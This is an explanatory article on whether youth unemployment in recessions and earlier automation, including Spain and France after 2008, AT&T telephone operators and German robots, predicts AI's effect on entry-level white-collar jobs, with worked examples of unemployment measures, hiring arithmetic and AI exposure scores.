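# Youth unemployment as a precedent for AI's effect on entry-level white-collar work

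## What the comparison claims and how to test it

Youth unemployment is unemployment among people aged 15 to 24. It is usually higher than unemployment among older adults, and it tends to climb faster in a recession, when firms let temporary contracts lapse, dismiss their newest staff and stop advertising openings. Since 2025 economists have debated whether artificial intelligence will have a similar effect on people seeking or starting their first regular office job after education. A forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a company that develops and sells AI, set off much of the debate. In an interview with the American news site Axios (*Behind the Curtain*, 28 May 2025), he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The forecast period ends in May 2030.

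By 2026 opinion had split, even inside Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, reports that Amodei changed his position. In May 2026 he argued that people whose work is 90% automated would expand the remaining 10%, and in June that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. In July the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, but noted softer hiring of young workers in the jobs most open to AI. Economists elsewhere also disagree. In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford called AI part of the explanation for graduates' difficulties. David Deming of Harvard put more weight on remote work, because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, and Anders Humlum of Chicago observed that the firms paying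 most for AI were hiring the most. At the time, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment at 5.7% for graduates aged 22 to 27 and 4.1% for all workers. According to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), the graduate rate rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, then eased to 5.2% in the third quarter.

### Rate, ratio and NEET

The youth unemployment rate is the share of the labour force aged 15 to 24 that is unemployed. The labour force is everyone who works or seeks work. The German statistical office's page *Youth unemployment rate* (Destatis) defines unemployed people as those who have no job, have looked for one in the past four weeks and can start within two. The rate leaves out full-time students who don't want a job, so Eurostat's *Glossary:Youth unemployment* (2023) also defines a youth unemployment ratio, which divides the same number of unemployed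 people by the whole population of that age. A third measure, NEET, is the share of the whole age group that is not in employment, education or training. Eurostat (2026) counts non-formal training, such as courses and seminars, as education or training.

Suppose that out of 100 young people, 40 are in the labour force and 8 of those are unemployed. The unemployment rate is 8 out of 40, or 20%, and the unemployment ratio is 8 out of 100, or 8%. If the 8 have all left education, and 55 of the 60 people outside the labour force are studying, the NEET rate is 8 plus the remaining 5, out of 100, or 13%.

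The youth unemployment rate can be far higher than the ratio. The International Labour Organization's *Youth jobs count* (2012) gave Spain a rate above 54% and a ratio of close to 21%, and Germany a rate of about 8% and a ratio of 4%. Dividing the ratio by the rate gives the share of young people in the labour force, roughly two in five in Spain and half in Germany. A youth rate of 25% therefore does not mean that one young person in four is unemployed. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported that Eurostat considers this a common misunderstanding.

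All these figures can improve without anyone finding a job. If 4 of the 8 unemployed people in the example give up and enrol on a master's course, 36 remain in the labour force and 4 are unemployed. The rate drops from 20% to 11%, the ratio from 8% to 4% and NEET from 13% to 9%, but the number of people with jobs is still 32. If those 4 instead stop looking for work and stay at home, the rate and the ratio fall by the same amount, but NEET stays at 13%. The Independent considered whether young people stay in higher education for lack of work, but found little sign of this in France, where the share of 20- to 24-year-olds in education was 51% in 2005, before the euro crisis, and about the same afterwards.

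The official American rate has the same weakness. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind that rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had finished a bachelor's degree and left education. Including what they call the "sidelined unemployed", graduates who want a job but are not actively searching, raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points. Neither rate rose significantly in summer 2026 relative to earlier summers. The comparison has to be between summers because graduates' unemployment is normally nearly two points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year.

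First-time job seekers are also hard to count by occupation, because this survey classifies unemployed people by their previous job. A graduate who has never had a regular job may have none to report, and so would not raise the unemployment rate for, say, programmers. In a March 2026 study, Anthropic gave this as one reason why unemployment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had stayed flat while hiring fell. The rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in those occupations was 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a drop that is barely statistically significant. Some of the people not hired may have stayed in another job or gone back to university. Others take work below their training and count as employed. When the New York Fed's graduate unemployment rate fell to 5.2%, the share of recent graduates in jobs that do not usually require a degree rose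 slightly to 42.5%.

### Hires and separations

One piece of bookkeeping holds for any group of workers, in any country and whatever the cause of a change:

employment next year = employment now + hires − separations − workers who age out of the group

A separation is the end of a job for any reason, such as dismissal, resignation or an expired contract. When the group is an age band, its employment also changes as workers age in and out. Most studies of AI define young workers as those aged 22 to 25, so an employee who turns 26 leaves the group without leaving the firm. If the four ages are equally common, about a quarter of the group leaves this way every year, and only new hires and employees who turn 22 replace them.

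Suppose a firm has 100 juniors and 30% of them leave the group each year because they resign, are promoted or age out. Hiring 30 a year keeps the number at 100. If the firm cuts hiring to 20, it has 100 − 30 + 20 = 90 juniors after one year. In the second year 30% of the 90, or 27, leave, and 90 − 27 + 20 = 83 remain, though the firm has dismissed nobody. The number keeps falling, a little more slowly each year, until it levels off at 20 ÷ 0.3, or about 67 juniors, when as many leave as are hired. The one-third cut in hiring eventually reduces junior jobs by one-third, and about half of that loss comes within two years.

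Over those two years, 20 people who would have started at the firm did not, and layoff counts do not include them. The size of the fall is realistic. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a 16% relative decline in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

How quickly a hiring cut reduces headcount depends on turnover. Suppose the same firm has 100 senior staff, of whom 10% leave each year, and cuts senior hiring by the same third, from 10 a year to 6.7.

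| Years after the cut | Juniors (30% leave each year) | Senior staff (10% leave each year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 97 |
| 2 | 83 | 94 |
| 5 | 72 | 86 |
| Eventually | 67 | 67 |

After two years the firm has 17% fewer juniors and 6% fewer senior staff, although it treated both groups alike. Any broad hiring freeze will reduce young staff faster than older staff, whether the reason is weak sales, expensive credit or a merger, so a fall concentrated among young workers is, on its own, weak evidence of an effect from AI.

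Dismissals work differently because laws and contracts affect which workers are cheapest to let go. In Spain and France after 2008, employment protection (rules that make dismissal costly or slow) covered permanent staff far better than young people on temporary contracts.

### AI exposure scores

To separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes hiring, researchers rank occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do, speed up or is already used for. The best-known scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, who started from O*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 sorted the work into three classes:

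- E0, no exposure: a language model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a person with a chatbot such as ChatGPT could do the task in half the time or less, at the same quality.
- E2, exposure through software: the model alone would not halve the time, but software that developers could build on top of it would.

An occupation's score is the weighted share of its tasks that are exposed. Alpha counts only E1 tasks, beta adds E2 tasks at half weight, and zeta adds them at full weight. For an occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, two of them E1 and four E2, alpha is 0.2, beta 0.4 and zeta 0.6. Eloundou and colleagues use beta by default, and estimated that 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least half. Exposure mostly rises with the preparation a job requires. None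 of the workers in O*NET's lowest preparation group were in occupations more than half exposed, compared with 34.5% in the fourth of its five groups, which includes much graduate work. This is the main reason why worry about AI centres on office workers and graduates, whereas industrial robots mostly threatened manual jobs.

These are 2023 judgements about what was technically possible. Eloundou and colleagues admit that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that their raters knew language models better than they knew most of the occupations. Human and GPT-4 ratings correlated at 0.59 on beta and only 0.22 on alpha.

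Anthropic's Economic Index instead measures how people use the company's model, Claude. According to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Anthropic's researchers have Claude sort users' conversations into automation, where the user hands over a whole task such as a translation, and augmentation, where the user and the model work on it together. The split in January 2026 was about even. In its March study, Anthropic combined such records with the beta scores into a measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if it is feasible on the 2023 ratings and Claude users do it often enough at work. Automated use gets full weight and augmentation half, and tasks count in proportion to the time workers spend on them. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure there was 33%.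 Across all occupations, 30% of American workers had an observed exposure of zero.

The two approaches partly agree, since tasks that the 2023 raters judged infeasible made up just 3% of Claude use. But across 756 occupations, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 between the Eloundou scores and observed exposure, so either measure accounts for only about two-fifths of the variation in the other. A study can therefore class the same occupation as exposed or unexposed depending on the score it uses. In the June edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage. Respondents generally put the share of their tasks that AI could do above the observed figure for their occupation, and those in their first year of work put it about 10 percentage points higher than those with at least 15 years' experience. The sample leans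 heavily towards programmers and managers, so it is a poor guide to the workforce as a whole.

None of these scores measures job loss. Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure without distinguishing work that AI would help people do from work it would take away from them. When a task takes half the time, an employer can keep half the staff or sell twice the output, depending on demand for the product. A job may also survive because one essential task still needs a person. Anthropic's March study cites an earlier attempt to score American jobs by how easily firms could move them abroad. About a quarter looked vulnerable, but ten years later most of those still had healthy employment growth. The study's own measure is a slightly better predictor. Each additional 10 points of observed exposure is associated with a 0.6-point lower US Bureau of Labor Statistics projection of job growth for 2024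 to 2034. The beta scores alone show no such relation.

AI exposure is also correlated with other job characteristics. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and Simon (2026) calculated average exposure scores from 0.069 in construction and extraction to 0.741 in computer and mathematical work. Occupations at the two ends differ in pay, schooling and the scope for working from home, and a slump in the technology industry alone would make exposed jobs look worse.

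### The four tests

In both Amodei's forecast and past recessions, new entrants to the job market lose early. How well past recessions predict AI's effects depends on whether the two are also alike in who bears the loss, how much of it comes through reduced hiring rather than layoffs, what causes it and how long it lasts.

Determining who bears the loss requires comparing young workers with incumbents, the workers already established in a firm, within the same occupation and if possible the same firm. The comparison has to allow for turnover because, as the table above shows, a young group can shrink faster than an older one even when employers treat both the same. A larger cut in hiring of young people than of experienced people is therefore clearer evidence than a faster decline in the young group.

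Entry-level employment can fall through fewer hires or more separations. Extra dismissals affect people who have a job, a work history and perhaps a claim to benefits, while a hiring cut affects people who have none of these yet. Axios described a sequence that Amodei and others feared, in which firms stop opening new jobs, then stop filling vacancies, and only then replace existing staff. If that is the order, hiring of young people should weaken well before layoffs rise, so a low layoff rate in the early stages is not evidence against the forecast.

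Cause is harder to establish. Most of the AI studies rely on difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one, for example young workers in exposed and unexposed occupations before and after ChatGPT. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Deming's point about timing and the findings of Frank and colleagues both challenge that assumption, and Fairlie and Wu found it difficult to choose a base year because the pandemic had disrupted the years just before. Anthropic's comparison of unemployment rates could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so a smaller effect may go unnoticed. Job losses on the scale Amodei forecasts would be easy to detect. Anthropic estimates that US unemployment would rise from 4% to 13% if every worker in the most exposed tenth lost their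 job.

A test of the comparison has to measure how long the loss lasts, both for the jobs and for the people. After a recession, firms resume hiring as demand returns, but people who left education in the bad years may suffer scarring, a lasting loss of earnings or employment from a poor start. If AI takes over the tasks that firms used to give to juniors, demand can recover without the openings returning, and the firm in the example stays at 67. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so even the longest series on generative AI and jobs covers only about four years, and people who missed a first job in 2024 or 2025 have barely begun the careers in which scarring would show.

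## Spain and France after 2008: temporary workers lose their jobs first

Spain is the strongest example of young people losing the most when jobs disappear. Its youth unemployment rate rose from about 18% in 2007, at the end of a long housing boom, to 55.5% in 2013. France entered the financial crisis with a similar overall unemployment rate and similar labour laws, but its unemployment rose far less. Economists have compared the two countries to find out how much of Spain's rise came from the slump and how much from the contracts Spanish firms gave their newest staff.

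### Why firms cut the newest jobs first

Swedish law contains a last in, first out rule, under which an employer who cuts posts dismisses the most recently hired workers first. Spanish employers tended to follow the same order without such a rule because it was cheaper. A firm can let a temporary contract expire and pay little or nothing. To dismiss a permanent employee, it has to pay severance, which grows with every year of service, and may have to defend its decision in court. It also loses the knowledge of its products, clients and systems that it paid to teach a ten-year employee. Someone who joined six months ago has learned less and still takes up colleagues' time.

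Bentolila, Cahuc and colleagues describe Spain's dismissal rules at the time in *Two-Tier Labor Markets in the Great Recession* (2010). A firm owed a permanent employee 20 days' pay per year of service for a dismissal on valid economic grounds and 45 days for an unfair one. Firms usually paid the 45 days even when they had good economic reasons, because they lost about three in four court cases. A 2002 law also let them skip the hearing and the notice period by admitting at once that a dismissal was unfair and paying the 45 days. A worker whose temporary contract ran out received 8 days' pay per year of service, or in some cases nothing.

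The table applies these rules to a worker who earns €60 a day. Most temporary contracts could last two years at most.

| Years of service | Permanent, unfair dismissal (45 days) | Permanent, economic grounds (20 days) | Temporary, contract expires (8 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €2,700 | €1,200 | €480 |
| 2 | €5,400 | €2,400 | €960 |
| 8 | €21,600 | €9,600 | – |
| 15 | €40,500 | €18,000 | – |

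Suppose a firm has 20 permanent staff with eight years' service each and 10 temporary staff with one year each, and it has to cut six posts. Dismissing six permanent employees would cost €129,600 (€21,600 each), while letting six temporary contracts run out would cost €2,880 (€480 each). The firm may let the temporary staff go even if they are better at the job. If each of them produced €3,000 a year more than a permanent colleague, the firm would still need about seven years to recover the extra €21,120 it would cost to dismiss the colleague instead. Recent hires are cheaper to dismiss even where everyone has a permanent contract, since dismissing an employee with one year's service costs an eighth as much as dismissing one with eight.

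An employer whose sales collapse and one whose software now does part of the office work face the same dismissal costs, and both save money by dismissing the newest staff first. Costly dismissal, like high turnover, can therefore concentrate job losses among young workers in either case. American firms face much lower costs. On a 2003 index of employment protection by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, the United States scored 0.7 out of 6, the lowest of all, against 3.0 for France and 3.1 for Spain. Severance can explain little of what happens to young Americans, although firms there also have reason to keep the people they have trained.

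### Insiders and outsiders

Unemployed young people can rarely win jobs by offering to work for less. The economists Assar Lindbeck and Dennis Snower explained why in a series of publications that began in 1984. Their insider–outsider theory separates insiders, who are costly to replace, from outsiders, who are unemployed or lack this protection. A firm that replaces an insider with an outsider pays for severance, recruitment and training. Insiders can therefore keep their wages above what outsiders would accept, as long as the difference is less than the cost of replacing them.

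The permanent employee in the example earns about €21,900 a year. If an unemployed graduate offered to do the same job for €18,000, the firm would save €3,900 a year. But it would first have to pay €21,600 in severance and perhaps €3,000 to recruit and train the graduate. It would need more than six years to break even, so it has no reason to accept.

Collective agreements often rule out hiring newcomers for less. They covered more than 80% of Spanish workers and more than 90% of French workers, although only about 15% and 8% belonged to a union. In Spain, an industry's agreement applied automatically to every firm in its area and often set wage floors above the legal minimum. Lindbeck and Snower also argued that insiders can refuse to help or train newcomers who undercut them, making those newcomers less productive.

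After a slump there are fewer insiders, and those who remain have little reason to accept lower wages so that firms can rehire the others. Unemployment can then stay high long after the original shock has passed, which economists call hysteresis. Spanish pay was consistent with this theory. Real hourly earnings grew by 0.3% a year from 1998 to 2007, and by 2.5% a year in 2008 and 2009, while employment fell by 4.6% a year. Some of that acceleration probably came from low-paid workers losing their jobs, which raises the average pay of those still employed.

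### Two-tier contracts

Insiders also have political weight, which helps to explain how Spain and France loosened their labour laws. Governments left the protection of permanent staff largely in place and let firms hire newcomers on temporary contracts. Economists call the result a two-tier or dual labour market. Felgueroso, García-Pérez and colleagues trace the Spanish version to a 1984 reform that let firms hire temporary workers without any particular reason (*Does limiting temporary work improve employment stability?*, 2026). By the early 1990s more than 30% of Spanish workers had a temporary contract, the highest share in Europe. The government abolished this type of contract in 1994 and again required firms to have a reason for temporary hiring, but the authorities hardly checked.

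France allowed temporary contracts only in nine listed situations, such as replacing an absent employee or meeting a seasonal peak. Bentolila and colleagues argue that Spain was in practice stricter than France on permanent jobs and looser on temporary ones. The two countries' OECD scores for employment protection are nearly identical, but they average both kinds of contract and so don't show that the gap in protection between permanent and temporary workers was much wider in Spain.

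Olivier Blanchard and Augustin Landier studied the French version in a 2002 paper on the "perverse effects" of partial reform. When a fixed-term contract ends, the firm can let the worker go at almost no cost, or offer a permanent contract and accept the full cost of any later dismissal. It will keep only workers who are clearly worth that risk and fill the other posts with new temporary staff. Temporary contracts encourage firms to create jobs, but also to end them, so unemployment may rise or fall. Even if it falls, young people may be worse off, because they go through more short jobs and spells of unemployment before they get a permanent job. In French data on young workers since the early 1980s, Blanchard and Landier found that turnover had risen substantially, while spells of unemployment had not become much shorter.

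### Job losses in 2008 and 2009

Unemployment was near 8% in both countries just before the crisis. By the end of 2009 it was about 10% in France and 19% in Spain. The figures below come from Bentolila and colleagues.

| | France | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, end of 2007 | 7.5% | 8.7% |
| Unemployment rate, end of 2009 | 9.7% | 18.9% |
| Temporary share of employees, end of 2007 | 14.3% | 30.9% |
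| Temporary share of employees, end of 2009 | 13.1% | 25.1% |
| GDP, yearly change in 2008–2009 | −1.1% | −2.2% |
| Employment, yearly change in 2008–2009 | −0.3% | −4.6% |
| Temporary jobs lost since the end of 2007 | 324,000 | 1.38 million |
| All jobs lost, net of new ones | 277,000 | 1.33 million |

Spanish output fell twice as fast as French output, and Spanish employment about fifteen times as fast. In both countries the loss of temporary jobs was larger than the total loss, so the number of other jobs rose slightly, by about 50,000 in each. Temporary jobs accounted for the whole net loss even in France, where only one employee in seven was temporary. The countries differed in how many temporary workers firms could shed. These are net figures. Some permanent staff lost their jobs while firms made other workers permanent, which also lowers the count of temporary jobs without putting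 anyone out of work.

The table does not distinguish fewer hires from more separations, and for temporary staff the distinction is partly artificial. An expired contract counts as a separation, but the worker becomes unemployed because no new contract follows. Nine in ten new hires in Spain were on temporary contracts, which lasted little more than three months on average in the data that Bentolila and colleagues used. A firm with 100 temporary workers therefore had to sign about 350 contracts a year to keep that number steady. If it signed a third fewer, the number would eventually fall to 67, with more than four-fifths of the drop in the first six months. In the earlier example of a hiring cut, where 30% of junior staff left each year, it took two years to get halfway. Spanish firms could cut a large part of their workforce very quickly, mostly without dismissing anyone.

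### How much of the rise came from contracts

Spain also had a much bigger building industry than France and a deeper slump. To isolate the effect of the contracts, Bentolila and colleagues built a version of the standard search-and-matching model, in which unemployed people and vacancies take time to find each other and jobs end when they are no longer worth keeping. A new hire gets a temporary contract with probability p, which is 0.91 in Spain and 0.85 in France. Every job starts at the highest productivity, which random shocks then change.

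When a temporary contract ends, the firm looks at the job's productivity again. If it is above a threshold, εc, the worker becomes permanent, and otherwise the job ends at no cost. A firm closes an established permanent job only if productivity falls below another threshold, εd. It must then wait for permission and pay a firing cost, f. This cost covers the expense of disputes and procedures rather than severance as such, because severance goes to the worker and lower wages can offset it. The calibrated value is 2 quarters of average wages in Spain and 1.33 in France. The gap between the thresholds is:

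εc − εd = (r + μ) ÷ (r + σ) × (σf + B)

Here r is the interest rate, μ the rate at which shocks arrive, σ the rate at which firms obtain permission to dismiss, and B the value to a worker of being unemployed, which combines benefits with the chance of another job. Since the right-hand side is positive, the productivity threshold for keeping a job is higher for a temporary worker than for a permanent one, and the gap grows with the firing cost. With the values chosen for each country, the firing cost alone creates a gap of 0.2 of an average quarterly wage in Spain and less than 0.07 in France. A worker whose productivity lies between the two thresholds keeps a permanent job but loses a temporary one.

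Bentolila and colleagues set the model's parameters to match both countries in 2005–2007, then represented the recession by cutting the productivity of all jobs. A cut of 10% reproduced French unemployment. They then gave Spain the French rules and compared the resulting rise in unemployment with the rise under Spain's own rules. In their preferred version of this comparison, firing costs and unemployment benefits stay tied to wages before the crisis. In the other, both adjust to wages in the slump, which makes pay more flexible.

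| Rules applied to Spain | Rise in unemployment, preferred version | Rise in unemployment, flexible wages |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish rules | 7.4 points | 7.3 points |
| French firing costs and French share of temporary hires | 4.1 points | 5.9 points |
| French firing costs only | 6.1 points | 7.3 points |

In the preferred version of the model, French rules would have avoided 3.4 points of the 7.4-point rise in Spanish unemployment, or about 45%. With flexible wages, the share drops to about 20%. If Spain had adopted only French firing costs and kept using temporary contracts as freely as before, it would have avoided about 17% of the rise in the preferred version and none with flexible wages. The preferred version fits the facts better because Spanish real wages rose in the slump. Under Spanish rules, the simulated rise in French unemployment increases from 1.2 to 3.1 points.

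The 45% is the best available estimate of how much the contracts mattered, but it depends on several debatable choices. When a fall in productivity was the only shock, productivity had to drop 23% for the model to match Spanish unemployment. The model also put the share of workers on temporary contracts in the recession at 38%, when the actual share had fallen to 27%. Bentolila and colleagues obtained a good fit only after they also made it harder for Spanish workers to be matched with vacancies. They did this because construction had lost 36% of its jobs and few Spaniards moved to regions with more work. In 2003 only 0.23% of 15- to 24-year-olds moved between regions, compared with 3.8% in France.

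Construction also makes it harder to compare the two countries' rules. It accounted for 13.3% of Spanish employment in 2007 and 6.9% of French, and builders hired heavily on temporary contracts. When Bentolila and colleagues replace the Spanish share of temporary hires with the French one, they also remove part of the effect of the building boom. They defend this by arguing that cheap temporary labour had encouraged the boom. If low interest rates would have caused it anyway, their 45% estimate is too high. But they consider the estimate conservative because they counted only part of the cost of dismissal.

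The comparison stops at the end of 2009, several years before Spanish unemployment peaked. Its model does not distinguish workers by age, so it estimates only how much the contracts added to overall unemployment. Measuring the effect on young people requires other data.

### Young people in the Spanish slump

Young workers in Spain were exposed because so many of them held temporary contracts. In 2021, before Spain restricted these contracts, about 65% of workers aged 15 to 24 had one, compared with 21% of those aged 25 to 54. After 2008, according to la Caixa Foundation's *Have the labour reforms reduced the temporary employment rate among young workers?*, young people in temporary jobs suffered most from job cuts and the lack of openings. The youth unemployment rate was 37.7% in 2009, rose every year until 2013, and was still 32.5% in 2019.

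The number of young people in work shows the scale of the loss better than the unemployment rate does. In early 2015, shortly after unemployment peaked, Spain had 741,000 workers and 782,000 unemployed people aged 16 to 24, according to the Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social's *Informe trimestral de jóvenes y mercado de trabajo* (2026). The unemployment rate was 51%, but unemployed people made up 19.5% of the whole age group, and only 18.4% of the group had a job. By early 2026 the number of young workers had risen by 83%, to 1.35 million, and 27.6% of the age group had a job. The unemployment rate was 24.5%, still above its 2007 level, so for young Spaniards as a group the damage from a demand slump lasted well over a decade.

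In Spain, a gap in youth unemployment between graduates and less educated young people opened after the crisis of 2008. In 2002 the rate was between 21% and 22% at every level of schooling, but by 2024 it was 36.3% for those with lower secondary schooling or less and 19.5% for graduates. Spain lost mainly building and factory jobs. The number of private employees in market services fell by only 0.9% a year in 2008 and 2009, compared with 10.8% in manufacturing. Dario Amodei's forecast about AI concerns new graduates in offices, who were among the better protected young people in Spain. The Spanish case is therefore a much weaker precedent for which occupations AI might shrink than for how firms choose whom to let go.

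### Spain's 2021 reform

If young workers lose their jobs first because they are on temporary contracts, limiting those contracts should help them. Spain's government approved a reform to do this in December 2021, and it took full effect in April 2022. The reform abolished the contract for a specific project or service, which could last up to three years and which firms had used for much of their ordinary work. Since then, firms may hire temporary staff only to replace someone or to cover a temporary increase in activity, usually for no more than six months. They also pay a surcharge on contracts shorter than 30 days.

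The share of employees in Spain on temporary contracts fell from 26.3% in 2019 to 15.1% in early 2025, close to the EU average of 12.4%, according to BBVA Research's *Less temporary employment, more stable labor?* (2025). Most of the remaining excess over the EU average is in the public sector. The share was 27.0% there and 13.0% in private firms, according to *Encuesta de Población Activa. 3º trimestre 2025* (2025), a report by the trade union confederation CCOO. Among workers aged 15 to 24, the share fell from about 65% in 2021 to 42% in 2024, still three times the share among those aged 25 to 54.

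Felgueroso and colleagues examined whether the new contracts gave young people steadier work. They used social security records of 177,541 people who took their first job before the age of 30 between 2014 and 2023. Before the reform, 86% of them started on a temporary contract, and afterwards 46% did. However, the average length of a first job fell from 100 days to 94, while the average number of days worked in the first year rose from 176 to 186.

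The reform applied to the whole country at once, so there was no unaffected group for a simple comparison. Felgueroso and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences to compare provinces where firms had used more temporary contracts than the local mix of industries would imply with provinces where firms had used fewer. Before the reform, 10.2% of entrants in the heavy-use provinces started on a permanent contract, against 17.5% elsewhere. The reform closed 87% of this gap, but only 40% of the gap in the length of the first job and 14% of the gap in earnings. These figures measure how far the heavy-use provinces caught up and exclude any effect common to the whole country.

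Before the reform, about 75% of new entrants' ordinary permanent contracts lasted at least a year, and afterwards fewer than 60% did. Part of the fall is due to the reform, since permanent contracts now include jobs that firms would once have made temporary. Resignations accounted for about 60% of the endings both before and after, and the share of dismissals did not rise. But a permanent contract still protects newcomers far less than established employees. Severance grows with tenure, so the newest permanent staff are the cheapest to dismiss. Since 2012 unfair dismissal has cost 33 days' pay per year of service, or €1,980 after one year for the worker on €60 a day. Probation can also last up to six months.

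Firms also switched to another flexible contract, the intermittent permanent contract, which they can suspend without cost when there is little work. The share of new entrants starting on one rose from 1.4% before the reform to 20.8% afterwards. *Reforming Dual Labor Markets* (Conde-Ruiz, García and colleagues, 2025) used daily administrative records and likewise found that jobs had not lengthened in line with the fall in temporary contracts.

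Youth unemployment has fallen since the reform, from 35.0% in 2021 to 26.5% in 2024. It was 25.4% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Injuve's *Jóvenes de 16 a 24 años en la EPA* (2025), and 23.3% a year later, according to Qué!'s *La EPA del tercer trimestre eleva el paro al 10,18%* (2026). The la Caixa Foundation study by Godino, Molina and Suleman found no apparent harm to unemployment or participation from the reforms in Spain and Portugal, although critics of limits on temporary contracts expect firms to hire fewer young people when they lose the cheap contract.

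The improvement is much harder to credit to the reform. Youth unemployment had already fallen by 23 percentage points between 2013 and 2019, under the old rules. The economy has also grown strongly, and employment reached a record 22.85 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to INE's *Encuesta de población activa*. Overall unemployment was 10.2% that quarter, and the youth rate was 2.3 times as high, about the same ratio as in 2021, when overall unemployment was close to 15%. Young people's relative position has barely changed despite a large fall in temporary employment, so much of their disadvantage must have other causes, such as little experience and frequent moves between first jobs.

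Bentolila and colleagues' claim about how fast unemployment rises in a slump remains untested, because Spain has not had a recession since its 2021 reform took effect. In their simulations, the rise in unemployment was much smaller only when lower firing costs were combined with fewer temporary contracts. Spain made dismissal cheaper in 2012 and limited temporary contracts in 2021, so unemployment should rise less in a future recession than it did after 2008. The main doubt concerns new entrants who are on intermittent contracts or in the first year of a permanent one, because firms could still suspend or dismiss them more cheaply than established staff in a recession.

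## Telephone operators and industrial robots: when machines took entry-level work

Spanish firms shed young workers after 2008 because sales had collapsed. AI would remove entry-level jobs by doing the work itself, so earlier machines may be a better guide than recessions. In two cases, economists have followed both the people who held the jobs and the young people who would have taken them next. American telephone companies replaced many of their operators with automatic switches in the 1920s and 1930s. Women who were already operators suffered lasting losses, but later cohorts of young women were about as likely to work as before. German manufacturers installed robots on a large scale after 1994, and existing workers mostly kept their jobs while firms hired fewer new entrants.

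### American telephone exchanges, 1920–1940

In the early twentieth century, operators connected telephone calls by hand, plugging wires into a switchboard. By the early 1920s AT&T, the dominant telephone company, was the largest employer in the United States, and about half its staff were operators. Most were young white women; AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940. The job paid better than factory work, but turnover reached 40% a year, so exchanges had to keep hiring. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, estimate that nearly 14% of white, American-born women born around 1900 were operators at some point.

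Automatic switching gave each customer a telephone with a dial. Turning the dial sent electrical pulses that set switches at the exchange, so most local calls no longer needed an operator. AT&T's engineers expected the equipment to cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80%. Preparing an exchange took two to three years, but the changeover took a few minutes. The exchange needed its full staff until then, so it could not reduce their number gradually by leaving vacancies unfilled.

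Feigenbaum and Gross dated the changeovers from AT&T's records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Their main sample has 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 inhabitants in 1920, of which 261 changed over by 1940. These smaller cities usually changed over all at once, and similar ones often did so years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in 1924 and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used difference-in-differences to compare young women's work in cities that had and had not changed over, allowing for trends that vary with city size.

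AT&T automated mainly because manual switching became unwieldy as the network grew, and it automated bigger cities earlier. Before automation, young women's employment had followed similar trends in cities of similar size. Both facts make it less likely that some other local change explains the results.

The number of young white women working as operators immediately fell by 50–80% after a changeover, eliminating nearly 2% of the jobs held by this group. Because so many women held the job at some point, Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the change may have removed a possible first job for 10–15% of the largest cohorts.

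### What happened to the operators

Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual operators by finding the same women in two censuses ten years apart. Many had changed their surname on marriage, so the researchers used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their ancestors' pages. They traced 27,473 operators this way and compared them with working women of similar age and family situation from the same neighbourhoods.

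Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points (about one-third) less likely to still be operators than they would otherwise have been. Few moved to other jobs in the telephone industry. Among those who had been over 25, the changeover reduced the share with any job by about 7 percentage points, equal to more than half of the group's loss of operator jobs. For younger operators, the effect on employment was smaller and less certain.

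Women who kept working were 11 percentage points more likely to have changed occupation or industry and 10 points more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation than before. A US Women's Bureau survey covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 worked in other industries, and about a third were in neither group. Many of the operators had spent time unemployed, and many of those with new jobs earned less.

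Many operators would have left within ten years anyway, so these averages understate the harm to women who wanted to make a career of the job.

### Young women who came later

Feigenbaum and Gross found that the share of white women aged 16 to 25 with a job hardly changed after a changeover, rising 0.03 percentage points from an average of about 40%. The shares in school and married hardly changed either. Among those who worked, the mix of jobs shifted as follows.

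| Change after the switch among working women | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who were telephone operators | −1.9 points | −1.2 points |
| Share who were typists, stenographers or secretaries | +0.5 points | +0.6 points |
| Share who worked in restaurants | +1.2 points | +0.4 points |
| Typical pay of their occupations | −1.9% | −0.2% |

Women in their early twenties often moved into office work that paid about as well as operating a switchboard, while teenagers more often took lower-paid work waiting tables.

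The employment finding is uncertain. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.9. The lost operator jobs amounted to 0.7% of the age group, so employment could have fallen by as much as the number of jobs lost, though this is unlikely. The wage data are even less precise and cannot rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

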